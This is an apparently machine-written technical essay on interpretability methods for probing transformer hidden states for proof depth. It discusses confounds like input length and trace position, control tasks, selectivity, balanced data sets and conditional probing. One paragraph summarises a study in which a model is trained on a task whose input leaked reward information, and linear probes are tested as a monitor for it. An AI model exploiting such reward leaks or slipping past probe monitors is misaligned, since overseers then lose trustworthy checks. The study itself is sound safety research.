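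Depth can also correlate with simple counts because both correlate with the answer. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied small logic problems with 5 to 30 properties, no negation and depths from 0 to 6. They first proved that BERT, a transformer from 2018, could solve these problems, by constructing weights that make each layer perform one round of forward chaining. They then trained BERT on problems from two random generators. Rule-Priority draws the facts and rules first and then computes which statements are true. Label-Priority first decides which statements should be true and then draws facts and rules to match.

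BERT trained on Rule-Priority problems correctly answered 95.5 per cent of depth-6 queries from Rule-Priority and 57.3 per cent of those from Label-Priority. Both generators can produce every problem in the set, and the rules of logic are the same for both, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that BERT had learned statistical features of its training data instead of a reasoning procedure.

The number of rules is one such feature. Among Rule-Priority problems with more than 40 rules, well over half the queries are true. This is because the logic is monotonic, meaning that adding premises to a theory cannot undo a proof. All else equal, a statement is therefore more likely to be provable in a theory with more rules, whichever program generated the theory. More facts also make a statement more likely to be provable. A higher average number of conditions per rule makes it less likely, since a rule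 with three conditions applies less often than a rule with one.

To test whether BERT relied on the rule count, Zhang and colleagues discarded problems until true and false queries were about equally common at every rule count up to 80. The model trained on the original data fell from 95.5 to 88.3 per cent accuracy on depth-6 queries when tested on the balanced set. A model trained on balanced data did better on Label-Priority problems, scoring 68.1 per cent at depth 6, compared with 57.3 per cent for the model trained on the original data.

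Balancing gets expensive quickly. If a fraction $p$ of the problems with some feature value are true, and $p$ is above one half, a researcher has to discard true problems until only as many are left as there are false ones. That leaves $2(1-p)$ of the problems, so the generator has to produce $1/(2(1-p))$ times as many to begin with. For three features of the Rule-Priority data, Zhang and colleagues give these figures:

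| Problems with | Share of true queries | Extra data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times |
| also an average rule size of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20 times |
| also 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

(A fact counts here as a rule of size 1.) These are minimums for a single combination of values, and other combinations may be more lopsided. The list of features is open-ended, because any two can be combined into a new one, and some may be too complicated for a person to think of. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider it infeasible to remove them all.

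Later work has reduced the problem but not solved it. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* uses Rule-Priority data and distinguishes superficial features, such as token counts, which a linear classifier can use directly, from structural ones, such as the shape of the rule graph, which take nonlinear computation to recover. Both kinds correlated strongly with the answer in the original data. The researchers reduced these correlations by editing problems instead of only discarding them. When they remove a component, they add one of similar complexity, such as another rule with the same conclusion. The resulting problems look nearly alike but have opposite answers, so a linear shortcut would need very large weights to separate them, and standard training penalises large weights.

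*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) varies the difficulty of the training data. The task is to decide whether a path connects two points of a network, much as a chain of rules connects a fact to a query. A simplified one-layer transformer can follow paths of up to three steps. Such models rely more on the algorithm when most of the training networks are within their capacity, and more on heuristics when many have longer paths. A model trained on proofs too deep for its layers might likewise use statistical features, and then a depth probe would have no deductions to detect.

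All three papers are about predicting answers, but features that are balanced against the answer in a data set may still predict depth. By monotonicity, adding premises to a theory without negation can never raise a provable query's minimal depth, but it can lower it, as the extra fact and rule lowered Erin's from 2 to 1. In the Prolog benchmark, however, depth rises with the number of premises, because the generator adds premises to make deeper proofs. The direction of the correlation therefore depends on how researchers build the data, so a probe that relies on premise count could fail badly on problems from another generator.

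### Position in a written reasoning trace

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can also probe the hidden states of that text. A model that writes a proof of Erin's query will normally state "Erin is rough" before "Erin is white". Statement depth then rises with position in the text, so a statement-depth probe could succeed by detecting position. A model that writes each conclusion after its grounds almost has to follow this order, but a model can also work backwards from the query or repeat itself.

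Whether deeper problems lead to longer traces depends on the model. In the Prolog study, the Qwen3.5 models' output kept growing with depth until it reached their token limit. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote only modestly more on deeper problems, and Kimi K2.6 wrote the most at around depth 16 and less on deeper problems. Trace length is therefore a serious confound for some models and a mild one for others.

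*Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* reports how well linear probes can predict a token's relative position in a reasoning trace. The researchers collected traces from three small models on about 25,000 mathematics questions, cut each trace into ten equal parts, and trained the probes to predict which part a token came from. Chance accuracy was 10 per cent. With hidden states from a middle layer, the probes reached 30 to 36 per cent on traces of up to 16,000 tokens, but only 13 to 25 per cent on longer ones. Adding hidden states from the end of the question did not consistently improve accuracy.

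The label is a token's position divided by the trace's total length. A probe could approximate it from the token's position and the typical trace length, without any information about how much reasoning remains, and the researchers caution against reading their result as evidence of semantic progress. They also compared the probes with a baseline that divides the current position by the average trace length on the same benchmark, without using hidden states. On traces of up to 16,000 tokens from Qwen3-0.6B, the baseline's average error was 23.7 percentage points. The best of six probes had an error of 19.2, and three did worse than the baseline.

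Position can predict other labels too. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) classifies passages of reasoning by function, such as extracting information or giving the final answer. A classifier given only a passage's relative position predicted some of these labels well, especially those two, though probes on hidden states did better for every label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) raises the same concern about probes that predict whether a model will succeed from a given point in its reasoning. Success rates differ by position, so a probe could score well by inferring the position and predicting the usual success rate there.

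### Whether hidden states encode length and position

A confound can mislead a probe only if the hidden states contain it. Whether they contain token position depends partly on how the model represents word order. Some transformers add a separate code for each position to the token's vector. In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026), probes on such a model predicted position with an $R^2$ of 0.99 (1 is perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average) in the early layers, but $R^2$ fell sharply in the last layer. With rotary encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens, $R^2$ never exceeded 0.32.

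Most open language models now use rotary encoding, but position may still be a concern in them. The models in that experiment were encoders, where every token receives information from the whole text. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) found a source of positional information that encoders lack. In a causal model, the 10th token divides its attention among 10 tokens and the 100th among 100, so the attention weights depend on absolute position even if the underlying scores do not. Another source is the first token, which attends only to itself and acts as a fixed reference for the others. Both effects appeared in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, but they were concentrated in the first 25 tokens, and most logic problems are longer than that. Ruscio and colleagues measured attention and did not test how well a probe could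 read position from hidden states.

The evidence is more direct for text that the model writes itself. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) had models shorten sentences and used the models' activations to predict how many tokens they had already written. For Llama-2-7B, the attention output of the second layer gave an $R^2$ of 0.95, or 0.99 if the prompt specified a length. Their probe was a small nonlinear network, so this result does not show that a linear probe could do as well.

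*How Much is Left?* used linear probes to predict the length of Llama-3.1-8B's upcoming answer, some of them trained on the last token of the prompt, the position depth probes usually use. On a set of school mathematics problems, these last-token probes had an average error of 42.3 tokens, compared with 58.7 for always predicting the median length. A regression on the prompt's length and words, without hidden states, had an error of 50.5, achieving half of the probes' improvement over the median. The last token therefore contains information about the answer's length, and a good part of that information can be predicted from surface features of the question.

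None of these experiments decodes input length from the last token of a causal model with rotary encoding, the case that matters most for depth probes. The closest is *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), which used the last hidden state of a programming prompt to predict whether the model's code would be correct. Most of the probe's signal remained after the researchers removed the small part that prompt length could explain. The same correction may remove more of a depth probe's signal, because in a benchmark like the original Prolog one, length explains almost all the variation in depth.

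## Control tasks and selectivity

A probe's accuracy may come partly from its own training. Suppose a probe labels words by part of speech and predicts "noun" whenever it meets the word "table". The hidden states may contain nothing about nouns. They only need to identify the word, because the probe can learn from its training labels that "table" is a noun. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how accurate a probe can be through this kind of memorisation.

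### A random label for every word

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word of a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. For the control task, they draw a random tag for every distinct word in the vocabulary and use it wherever that word occurs. "Table" might count as an adverb in every sentence, and "cold" as a plural noun. They draw the tags in roughly the proportions found in real text, so guessing common tags helps about equally on both tasks.

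The inputs and the set of labels are the same as in the real task, but grammar is no help. A probe can succeed only by identifying each word from its hidden state and remembering the word's tag. It has no way to know the tag of a word that did not occur in its training data, so control accuracy has a ceiling. If a fraction $f$ of the test words also occurred in training, and a guess is right with probability $c$, the ceiling is

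$$f + (1-f)\,c$$

In ordinary text $f$ is close to 1, since most of the words on a page are common ones. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018 built from recurrent networks instead of a transformer. These are the results for its first layer, in per cent:

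| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe raises its tagging accuracy by 0.1 points and its accuracy at memorising arbitrary tags by 21.6 points. A probe that can learn almost any assignment of tags to words would probably score well on real tags too, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2 per cent.

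Selectivity can be negative. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to point from each word to the word it depends on grammatically. Sentences vary in length, so a fixed random position would not exist in every sentence. For the control task, they instead randomly assigned each word a rule to point to itself, the first word or the last word. The network with one hidden layer got 92.3 per cent on the real task and 93.0 per cent on the control, a selectivity of −0.7.

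Selectivity values are hard to compare across experiments. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) used a small nonlinear probe on RoBERTa and got 96 per cent accuracy on tagging and 63 per cent on the control task. That is a selectivity of 33, far above the 4.5 for a similar probe on ELMo. But they used 17 tags instead of 45, and they trained the control probe for only as many steps as the real one. That may have left it too little time to memorise, although Hewitt and Liang found that shorter training had little effect on their own tagging probes.

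### The layer with the lower score

Earlier studies had found that probes identify parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggested that the first layer represents them better. Hewitt and Liang compared both layers with a baseline that passed ELMo's trained word embeddings (one vector per word, regardless of context) through a recurrent network with random weights. The control column here is calculated from the other two.

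| Hidden states | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Of the two trained layers, the second has lower accuracy but higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely on word identity, which is easier to read there because that layer is closer to the word embeddings. Word identity is harder to read in the second layer, yet the linear probe loses only 0.6 points of accuracy, so more of its accuracy must come from something else.

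The control scores make it likely that ELMo's second layer has learned something about parts of speech, even though its accuracy is only 0.3 points higher than a random network's. They don't show which layer represents parts of speech better, and Hewitt and Liang leave that question open.

Studies of proof depth often report the layer with the highest probe accuracy. If length is easier to decode from some layers than others, that layer may be where length, rather than depth, is easiest to decode.

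### Are the random labels really absent from the model?

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task, since a model cannot have encoded labels that were randomly assigned after its training. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this assumption by training the same probes on GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset weights. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, it should have been the same for both.

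| Method | Control accuracy, GPT-2 | Control accuracy, reset copy | Selectivity on GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 74.5 | 7.7 | 19.8 |
| Nonlinear probe | 69.6 | 45.7 | 24.4 |
| Linear probe | 48.8 | 35.8 | 40.8 |

The paper's own method, prompting, uses no classifier on top of the hidden states. It trains 200 artificial input vectors, places them before the sentence, and has the frozen model produce the tag.

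All three control accuracies drop on the reset copy, so they depend on the hidden states as well as on the probe. The results for prompting also contradict each other. On the reset copy, it got 13.1 per cent on real tags, barely more than the 12.6 per cent from always choosing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns very little by itself, yet its selectivity is the lowest of the three. Li and colleagues concluded that the assumption behind control tasks is wrong.

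I think the objection succeeds against the sentence it targets and leaves most of the method standing.

 

GPT-2 cannot contain the random tags, but it does contain the identities of the words. As Hewitt and Liang noted, a control probe has to identify each word from its vector; it must also memorize the word's tag. Their linear probe's control accuracy ranged from 65.2 to 75.7 per cent depending on the hidden states. Prompting may therefore have low selectivity because it is good at extracting word identities from GPT-2, rather than because it learned tagging by itself.

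On this reading, control accuracy measures how well a given probe can pick out some feature from given hidden states and memorise a label for it. Because it depends on the hidden states too, it is a poor measure of the probe's power alone. This dependence is useful when decoding depth, because a researcher worried that length is a confound wants to know how easily the probe can read length from those states.

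### From words to whole problems

A depth probe on the last token reads one hidden state per problem, so the counterpart of a word is a theory together with its query. RuleTaker's program draws theories at random, so the same combination hardly ever occurs twice. This makes $f$ close to 0 in the formula for the ceiling, which leaves only $c$. With six equally common depths, control accuracy will be about 16.7 per cent for any probe on any model. A depth probe with 80 per cent accuracy would have a selectivity of 63.3, which is just its accuracy minus a constant.

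Control tasks can also assign random values to units larger than a word but smaller than a whole problem. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) probed the Pythia language models for how probable a token is after the one or two tokens before it. Their control tasks give a random value to each pair or triple of tokens. Because these targets are numeric, they define selectivity as a difference in $R^2$ instead of accuracy. Triples recur less often than single tokens, so a probe has fewer chances to memorise them, and a theory of 20 premises recurs far less often still. They also probed for a word's depth in the grammatical tree of its sentence. Unlike proof depth, this depth is a label on a single word, so the original method works without changes.

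A control task also works fairly well for statement depth. A statement such as "Erin is rough" occurs in many theories, so a researcher can give it the same random number in every theory and train the probe to order each problem's statements by these numbers. A probe that does this well can recognise statements and memorise a rank for each. For query depth, the researcher has to assign the random labels by some other feature that recurs across problems.

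### Features that can carry the random label

| One random depth for each | Example | What high control accuracy shows |
|---|---|---|
| Query string | Every "Erin is white" gets 4, whatever the theory | The probe can identify the query and memorise a depth for it |
| Length bin | Every problem of 100 to 119 tokens gets 2 | The probe can read length to within 20 tokens |
| Premise count | Every theory with 12 premises gets 0 | The probe can read the number of premises |
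| Query position | Every query that starts at token 90 gets 5 | The probe can read where the query starts |

The query string is the closest analogue of the word in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. With 20 names and 20 properties there are 400 queries without negation, and in a set of 100,000 problems each would recur often enough for a probe to memorise it. Memorising queries helps the probe predict real depth only if some queries usually have deeper proofs than others. Researchers can check this without a model by listing the most common depth for each query in the training data and using the list to predict the test labels.

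Premise counts recur even more, because RuleTaker's theories have between 2 and 25 premises, which leaves at most 24 totals to memorise. When prompts end with the query, the control for query position duplicates the length control. To separate them, researchers have to vary where the query appears.

Length, count and position are ordered, unlike words, so a random control assignment can be misleadingly hard to fit. Suppose a hidden state stores length as a single number, and a linear probe separates depth 1 from depth 3 with one threshold on that number. Suppose also that short, medium and long problems are equally common, and that short and medium ones have depth 1 while long ones have depth 3. The probe classifies every problem correctly. If the control task happens to assign depth 1 to short and long problems and depth 3 to medium ones, no single threshold fits, and the best possible accuracy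 is 67 per cent. Selectivity is then 33 points, even though the probe uses only length. Control labels that rise or fall steadily with length avoid this problem.

### Three controls on the same 200 problems

The invented data set of 200 problems, in which length predicts depth 90 per cent of the time, shows how much the choice of control matters. If the test problems have the same proportions and each probe makes the best use of the information in the hidden states, a probe that uses only length scores 90 per cent on the real task.

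Shuffling the labels across all problems leaves about as many 1s as 3s among the short problems and among the long ones, so length no longer predicts the label. Control accuracy is about 50 per cent, and selectivity is 90 − 50 = 40, which looks like success.

A control can instead assign one depth to all short problems and the other to all long problems. The probe that reads only length gets 100 per cent on this control, so its selectivity is 90 − 100 = −10. The two labels must differ, because independent random draws would give both groups the same label half the time, and any probe would then score 100 per cent. A perfect score on this control shows that the depth probe could be reading length, but not that it is, since hidden states that encode both length and depth would also allow that score.

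A third control shuffles the labels separately within each length bin. The short problems still have ninety 1s and ten 3s, but these are now assigned at random. Length predicts the shuffled labels exactly as well as it predicts the real ones, so the probe gets 90 per cent on both tasks and has a selectivity of 0.

The table adds two other kinds of hidden states, with selectivity in brackets.

| Hidden states encode | Real task | Shuffled labels | One label per length bin | Shuffled within bins |
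|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 90 | 50 (+40) | 100 (−10) | 90 (0) |
| Length and depth | 100 | 50 (+50) | 100 (0) | 90 (+10) |
| Depth only | 100 | 50 (+50) | 90 (+10) | 82 (+18) |

A probe can still reach 90 per cent accuracy on the bin labels when the hidden states encode only depth, because depth predicts length as well as length predicts depth. The 82 per cent arises similarly. A problem of depth 1 is short with probability 0.9, in which case its shuffled label is 1 with probability 0.9. It is long with probability 0.1, in which case its shuffled label is 1 with probability 0.1. The shuffled label therefore matches the true depth with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82.

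With one label per bin, the two accuracies are more useful separately than as a difference, because the difference is 0 for a model that encodes depth perfectly but also encodes length. The difference is more useful when labels are shuffled within bins. Selectivity is then 0 for length alone and positive whenever the hidden states add information beyond length.

This control has two weaknesses. First, the bins must be narrow, because if depth still rises with length inside a bin, a probe that reads only length will beat the control. Second, the possible gain is small when the confound is strong. In this data set, a probe that can already read length would gain only 10 points from knowing depth perfectly. In the original Prolog benchmark, where depth and length correlate at 0.97, the possible gain would be even smaller.

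### Controls for position in a reasoning trace

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* applies two controls of this kind to current transformers, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers run a model twice on the same question, once with written reasoning and once with an instruction to answer immediately. They copy the hidden state of one reasoning token into the last prompt token of the direct run, at the same layer. They label the copied state "recovering" if the model then answers correctly and "failed" if it doesn't. A linear probe predicts this label, rather than proof depth, from the state alone.

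States from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so position is a confound. The origin control assigns one random label to all states at the same position, much like assigning one label per length bin. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but randomizes which questions are labeled successes.

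The scores are AUROC values: the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen recovering state above a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. These are averages over 25 tasks, with one probe per task:

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Selectivity against it | 0.221 | 0.197 |
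| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against it | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The within-position figures are the stronger evidence. A probe that used only position would do about equally well on the real and the shuffled labels, but these probes do much better on the real labels on average, and all 50 have positive selectivity. The lowest is 0.042, for Qwen's probe on a task about judging causes, and that probe's selectivity against the origin control is slightly negative.

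The origin scores are harder to interpret. They are above 0.5, so the probes can decode position to some extent. But neighbouring positions often have opposite labels in this control, so a linear probe may fail to separate them even if the hidden states encode position well.

A probe can beat the within-position control without having found a property of individual reasoning steps, because shuffling also breaks the link between a label and its question. For LLaMA, 350 of the 9,120 questions had no recovering state, so a probe could score higher by recognising the kinds of question on which patching tends to fail. Similarly, a depth probe that beats a shuffle within length bins has found something other than length, but that could be another confound, such as the number of rules that conclude the query.

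### Shuffled labels, untrained models and input embeddings

Three simpler baselines are common in probing studies. Each replaces something different, so a researcher can rule out a different explanation when the real probe does clearly better.

| Baseline | What it replaces | What a clear win over it excludes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The link between problems and labels | Luck and some evaluation mistakes | Any confound |
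| Untrained model | The trained weights | That the architecture and the words are enough | Confounds that training made easier to read |
| Input embeddings | Everything the layers compute | That the words are enough, in the form in which the probe gets them | Surface features that the layers compute, including length |

A shuffled-label control detects mistakes such as test problems that were included in the training data. A probe with thousands of weights can memorise a few hundred problems with any labels, so if the same problems appear in the test set, it will score well even after shuffling. Without such a mistake, the control score is close to chance.

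In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) probed language models for geography. Their probes judged whether two countries share a border with 81 to 87 per cent accuracy. With randomly permuted labels, accuracy averaged over ten repeats was between 49 and 52 per cent. Liétard et al. call this difference selectivity, as Hewitt and Liang do, but they randomise differently. Hewitt and Liang give each word one random label, which a probe can memorise, whereas permuting labels across examples leaves no pattern to memorise.

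Liétard and colleagues also adapted the comparison to numeric targets, which suits probes that predict depth as a number:

$$\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}$$

If a depth probe is off by 0.6 steps on average, and by 1.5 steps after the labels are shuffled, the error reduction is 0.6. A negative value means the probe does worse on the real labels than on random ones. One linear probe, which predicted countries' populations from older word vectors, had a value of −0.242.

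*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, by Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), shows how little a shuffled-label control does against confounds. The researchers took 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, which stood for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction means finding the best explanation for an observation), and gave them to Qwen3-14B. A linear probe on layer 32 identified the type of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy, and a test with 5,000 random permutations gave p < 0.0002, the lowest value possible with that many permutations. But each type came from its own benchmark, so a probe that recognised the benchmark's style would also score 100 per cent.

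Sahoo and colleagues then used linear regression to predict the hidden states from the benchmark's identity, the number of answer options and the length of the response, and subtracted the prediction. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, which is chance, and they concluded that format explains the whole result. That conclusion is too strong, because reasoning type and benchmark coincide perfectly in their data, and no analysis of these 750 problems can separate them. Removing everything linked to the benchmark also removes everything linked to the type, so a linear probe's accuracy would have dropped to chance even if the model did represent types of reasoning.

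An untrained model can be a demanding baseline because its random layers still pass on information about the words in the input. On the reset copy of GPT-2, Li and colleagues' linear probe tagged 38.8 per cent of words correctly and their nonlinear probe 47.9 per cent, compared with 12.6 per cent for always choosing the most common tag. Hewitt and Liang's untrained baseline reached 96.3 per cent. Much of the gap between the two studies probably arises because Hewitt and Liang randomised only the recurrent network and kept the trained word embeddings, while Li and colleagues reset everything. Researchers decoding proof depth should therefore specify which weights they randomised.

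Causal attention can reveal a token's position even before training, so an untrained baseline may detect part of the length confound. The baseline will miss some of the confound if training improves the encoding of length, which is plausible for a model that has to track position in a text.

Fatima's *When Depth Adds Nothing* compares probes on a model's hidden states with probes on its input embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. The model was a small recurrent-depth transformer, which passes its hidden states through the same layers several times, and "depth" refers to the number of passes, not to proof depth. Fatima trained it by reinforcement learning on a task whose input leaked information about the reward, then trained linear probes after every pass to test whether they could serve as a monitor. All of them had an AUROC of 1.0, but so did probes on the input embeddings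 alone and probes on the model before reinforcement learning. A single bit recording whether the input contained the leak had an AUROC of 0.99. The probes after each pass therefore added nothing to what was already in the input, and Fatima recommends input-layer baselines for every study that probes such models at different loop depths.

For proof depth, the result of this baseline depends on how researchers combine the embeddings. The last token of a prompt is often the same full stop or answer cue in every problem. Unless the model adds position embeddings at the input, that token's embedding is then always identical. A probe trained on it can do no better than chance, so beating this baseline would prove very little.

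Averaging a problem's token embeddings preserves its mix of words but largely hides how many there are. If the long and short problems in the 200-problem data set had the same mix of words, a probe on the average would score about 50 per cent, and a probe that used only length information from the hidden states would score 40 points higher. Summing the embeddings keeps the information about length, so the sum is the fairer baseline for a depth probe.

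## Holding length, premise count and position fixed

Control tasks and baselines estimate how much of a probe's score could come from a confound. Researchers who suspect a particular confound, such as length, can test it more directly. They can choose problems in which length carries no information about depth, or give the probe the length as an input and measure how much adding the hidden states improves its score.

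### Equal numbers in every cell

In the invented set of 200 problems, guessing depth from length is right 90 per cent of the time because 180 of the problems are either short and shallow or long and deep. Suppose a researcher keeps only ten problems of each kind:

| | Short input | Long input |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Depth 3 | 10 | 10 |

Answering "depth 1" for short inputs and "depth 3" for long ones now gets 20 of the 40 problems right, or 50 per cent. No rule based only on these two length categories does better. A probe that scores 80 per cent on the balanced set must be using something else, although that could be another confound.

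The training problems should be balanced too. A probe trained on the original 200 problems may learn to rely on length even if the hidden states also encode depth. It would then fail on a balanced test, but that failure would not show that the hidden states lack information about depth.

Discarding problems to balance a data set can also distort the score. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, trained classifiers to predict gender from brain scans of 217 people. Men have larger brains on average, so brain size is a confound, much as length is for depth. The researchers dropped participants until brain size and gender no longer correlated significantly, which left 117 people for one type of scan. Accuracy often stayed the same or rose, when removing the confound should have lowered it. They traced this to the dropped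 cases, which tended to be hard to classify. In a simulated data set chosen because it showed the effect most clearly, accuracy rose from 59 to 80 per cent, and the classifier got 75 per cent of the dropped cases wrong, compared with 20 per cent of those kept.

The same thing could happen with logic problems. Suppose that short theories have 5 premises and long ones have 10, and that the hidden states encode only the fraction of premises that the proof needs. A chain of depth 1 needs two premises and a chain of depth 3 needs four.

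| Problem | Fraction needed | Number in the full set | Number in the balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, depth 1 | 0.4 | 90 | 10 |
| Long, depth 3 | 0.4 | 90 | 10 |
| Short, depth 3 | 0.8 | 10 | 10 |
| Long, depth 1 | 0.2 | 10 | 10 |

A probe can correctly classify the problems with fractions of 0.8 and 0.2, but performs at chance on those with 0.4. It gets 110 of 200 right in the full set (55 per cent) and 30 of 40 in the balanced set (75 per cent). Balancing raises accuracy without changing the hidden states, because it reduces the share of problems on which the probe performs at chance.

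Snoek and colleagues' conclusion that discarding cases is an inappropriate way to control for confounds is too strict for generated logic problems. A brain study needs a sample that represents real people, and men do have larger brains on average, but logic problems have no natural population that determines the right mix of lengths. Researchers can also generate more of the rare problems instead of discarding the common ones. They should still report accuracy for each combination of length and depth, because an overall score depends on the mix.

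### Problems that differ in depth but not in length

A generator can lengthen shallow problems by adding irrelevant premises. These may create a shorter proof, so the program has to rerun forward chaining to recompute the depth labels. The added premises should also resemble the ones the proof needs. If a researcher pads a theory about Erin with facts about Dave, a probe could count only the premises that mention Erin's properties. Irrelevant rules are harder to filter out if they share words with the proof and form their own chains but never reach the query.

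Shuffling the premises stops their order from revealing the order of the proof. The query's position should also vary independently of depth. For example, the query could come before the theory in half the problems at each depth and after it in the other half. In a causal model, the hidden states at the rule tokens can depend on the query only if the query comes first, so researchers should report results separately for the two arrangements.

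They can also build pairs of problems that differ in a single rule:

- Fact: Erin is cold.
- Rule: Cold people are rough.
- Rule: Rough people are white.
- Rule: White people are quiet.
- Query: Erin is quiet.

The query has depth 3. Replacing the last rule with "Cold people are quiet" reduces its depth to 1. The query and the number of premises stay the same, as does the length in tokens if "cold" and "white" take up the same number of tokens. But "cold" now occurs three times instead of twice, so a probe could learn to associate frequent mentions of the starting fact's property with shallow proofs.

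Two theories and two queries can remove this cue. Both theories begin with the fact "Erin is cold":

- Theory A: Cold people are rough. Rough people are white. White people are quiet. Quiet people are tall.
- Theory B: Cold people are quiet. Quiet people are white. White people are rough. Rough people are tall.

| | "Erin is rough" | "Erin is quiet" |
|---|---|---|
| Theory A | Depth 1 | Depth 3 |
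| Theory B | Depth 3 | Depth 1 |

The theories contain the same words equally often and prove the same statements. Each theory occurs once with each depth, and so does each query. A probe that identifies only the theory, or only the query, gets 50 per cent. To do better, it needs information about how the rules connect the fact to the query. (As printed, the rule that proves the shallower query comes earlier, so the rules still need shuffling.)

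### Several queries about one theory

Theory A alone allows a comparison within one problem, since its two queries have different depths but the same premises. Al-Negheimish and colleagues used this design, asking queries of several depths about one Prolog program. Their generator also defines each predicate (a property or relation) with only one rule, so a query never has competing rules that could lead to proofs of different depths.

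A probe can compare the last hidden states for two such queries, $h_a$ and $h_b$, by computing

$$w^{\top}(h_a - h_b)$$

and choosing query $a$ as the deeper one if the result is positive. If the length of the theory adds the same vector to both hidden states, the subtraction removes it. Even if length affects the hidden states in a more complicated way, it can't indicate which query is deeper, because it is the same for both.

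The same reasoning applies to ranking statements within one proof, as Zhong and colleagues do. This design fixes the total length and premise count, but the statements can still differ in form and position. A classifier trained only on each statement's wording and position can measure how much these cues explain.

Comparisons within a problem also test only whether the probe orders queries correctly by depth. A probe could rank every such pair correctly and still give a depth-1 query in one theory a higher score than a depth-3 query in another.

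### What hidden states add to surface features

Researchers who use an existing data set often cannot balance every surface feature. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose training two probes instead. One receives a baseline $B$, which for proof depth could contain the input length, the premise count and the query position. The other receives the same baseline together with the hidden states $h$. The gain is the difference in their performance:

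$$\text{gain} = \text{Perf}([B; h]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0])$$

The zero stands for a list of zeros that fills the place of the hidden states in the first probe's input.

A more common comparison subtracts the performance of a probe on $B$ alone from that of a probe on $h$ alone. This can mislead when the two contain different information. In the 200-problem set, a probe on hidden states that encode only the fraction of needed premises reaches 55 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for a probe on length. The hidden states look useless because the difference is −35 points. But multiplying the fraction by the total number of premises gives the number that the proof needs, which determines the depth. Even a linear probe can classify all 200 problems correctly given both, so the gain from conditional probing is 100 − 90 = 10 points.

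Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to a question Hewitt and Liang had left open, whether ELMo's first layer represents parts of speech better than its second. With the word embeddings as the baseline, the common comparison gave 0.20 bits of information for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. This halved the first layer's lead, so part of its apparent advantage came from information about the word itself. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information absent from the embeddings also remained available in deeper layers than the common comparison had suggested. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning on the embeddings did not change the pattern across layers.

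Snoek and colleagues reject a similar-looking method, in which researchers add the confounds to a classifier's inputs and report its accuracy. It is impossible to tell from that accuracy which inputs produced it. Conditional probing avoids this problem by subtracting the baseline's performance, but it assigns to length any information about depth that length and the hidden states share. The gain therefore measures only what the hidden states add, and they may contain much more information about depth.

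Accuracy can also make the gain look smaller than it is. Hewitt and colleagues therefore define a version in terms of usable information. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the family of probes under consideration, such as all linear ones, and let $f[r](y)$ be the probability that probe $f$ assigns to the correct label $y$ after receiving input $r$. The uncertainty that remains is

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[r](y)\right]$$

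where the infimum selects the best probe in the family. The hidden states then add

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, h)$$

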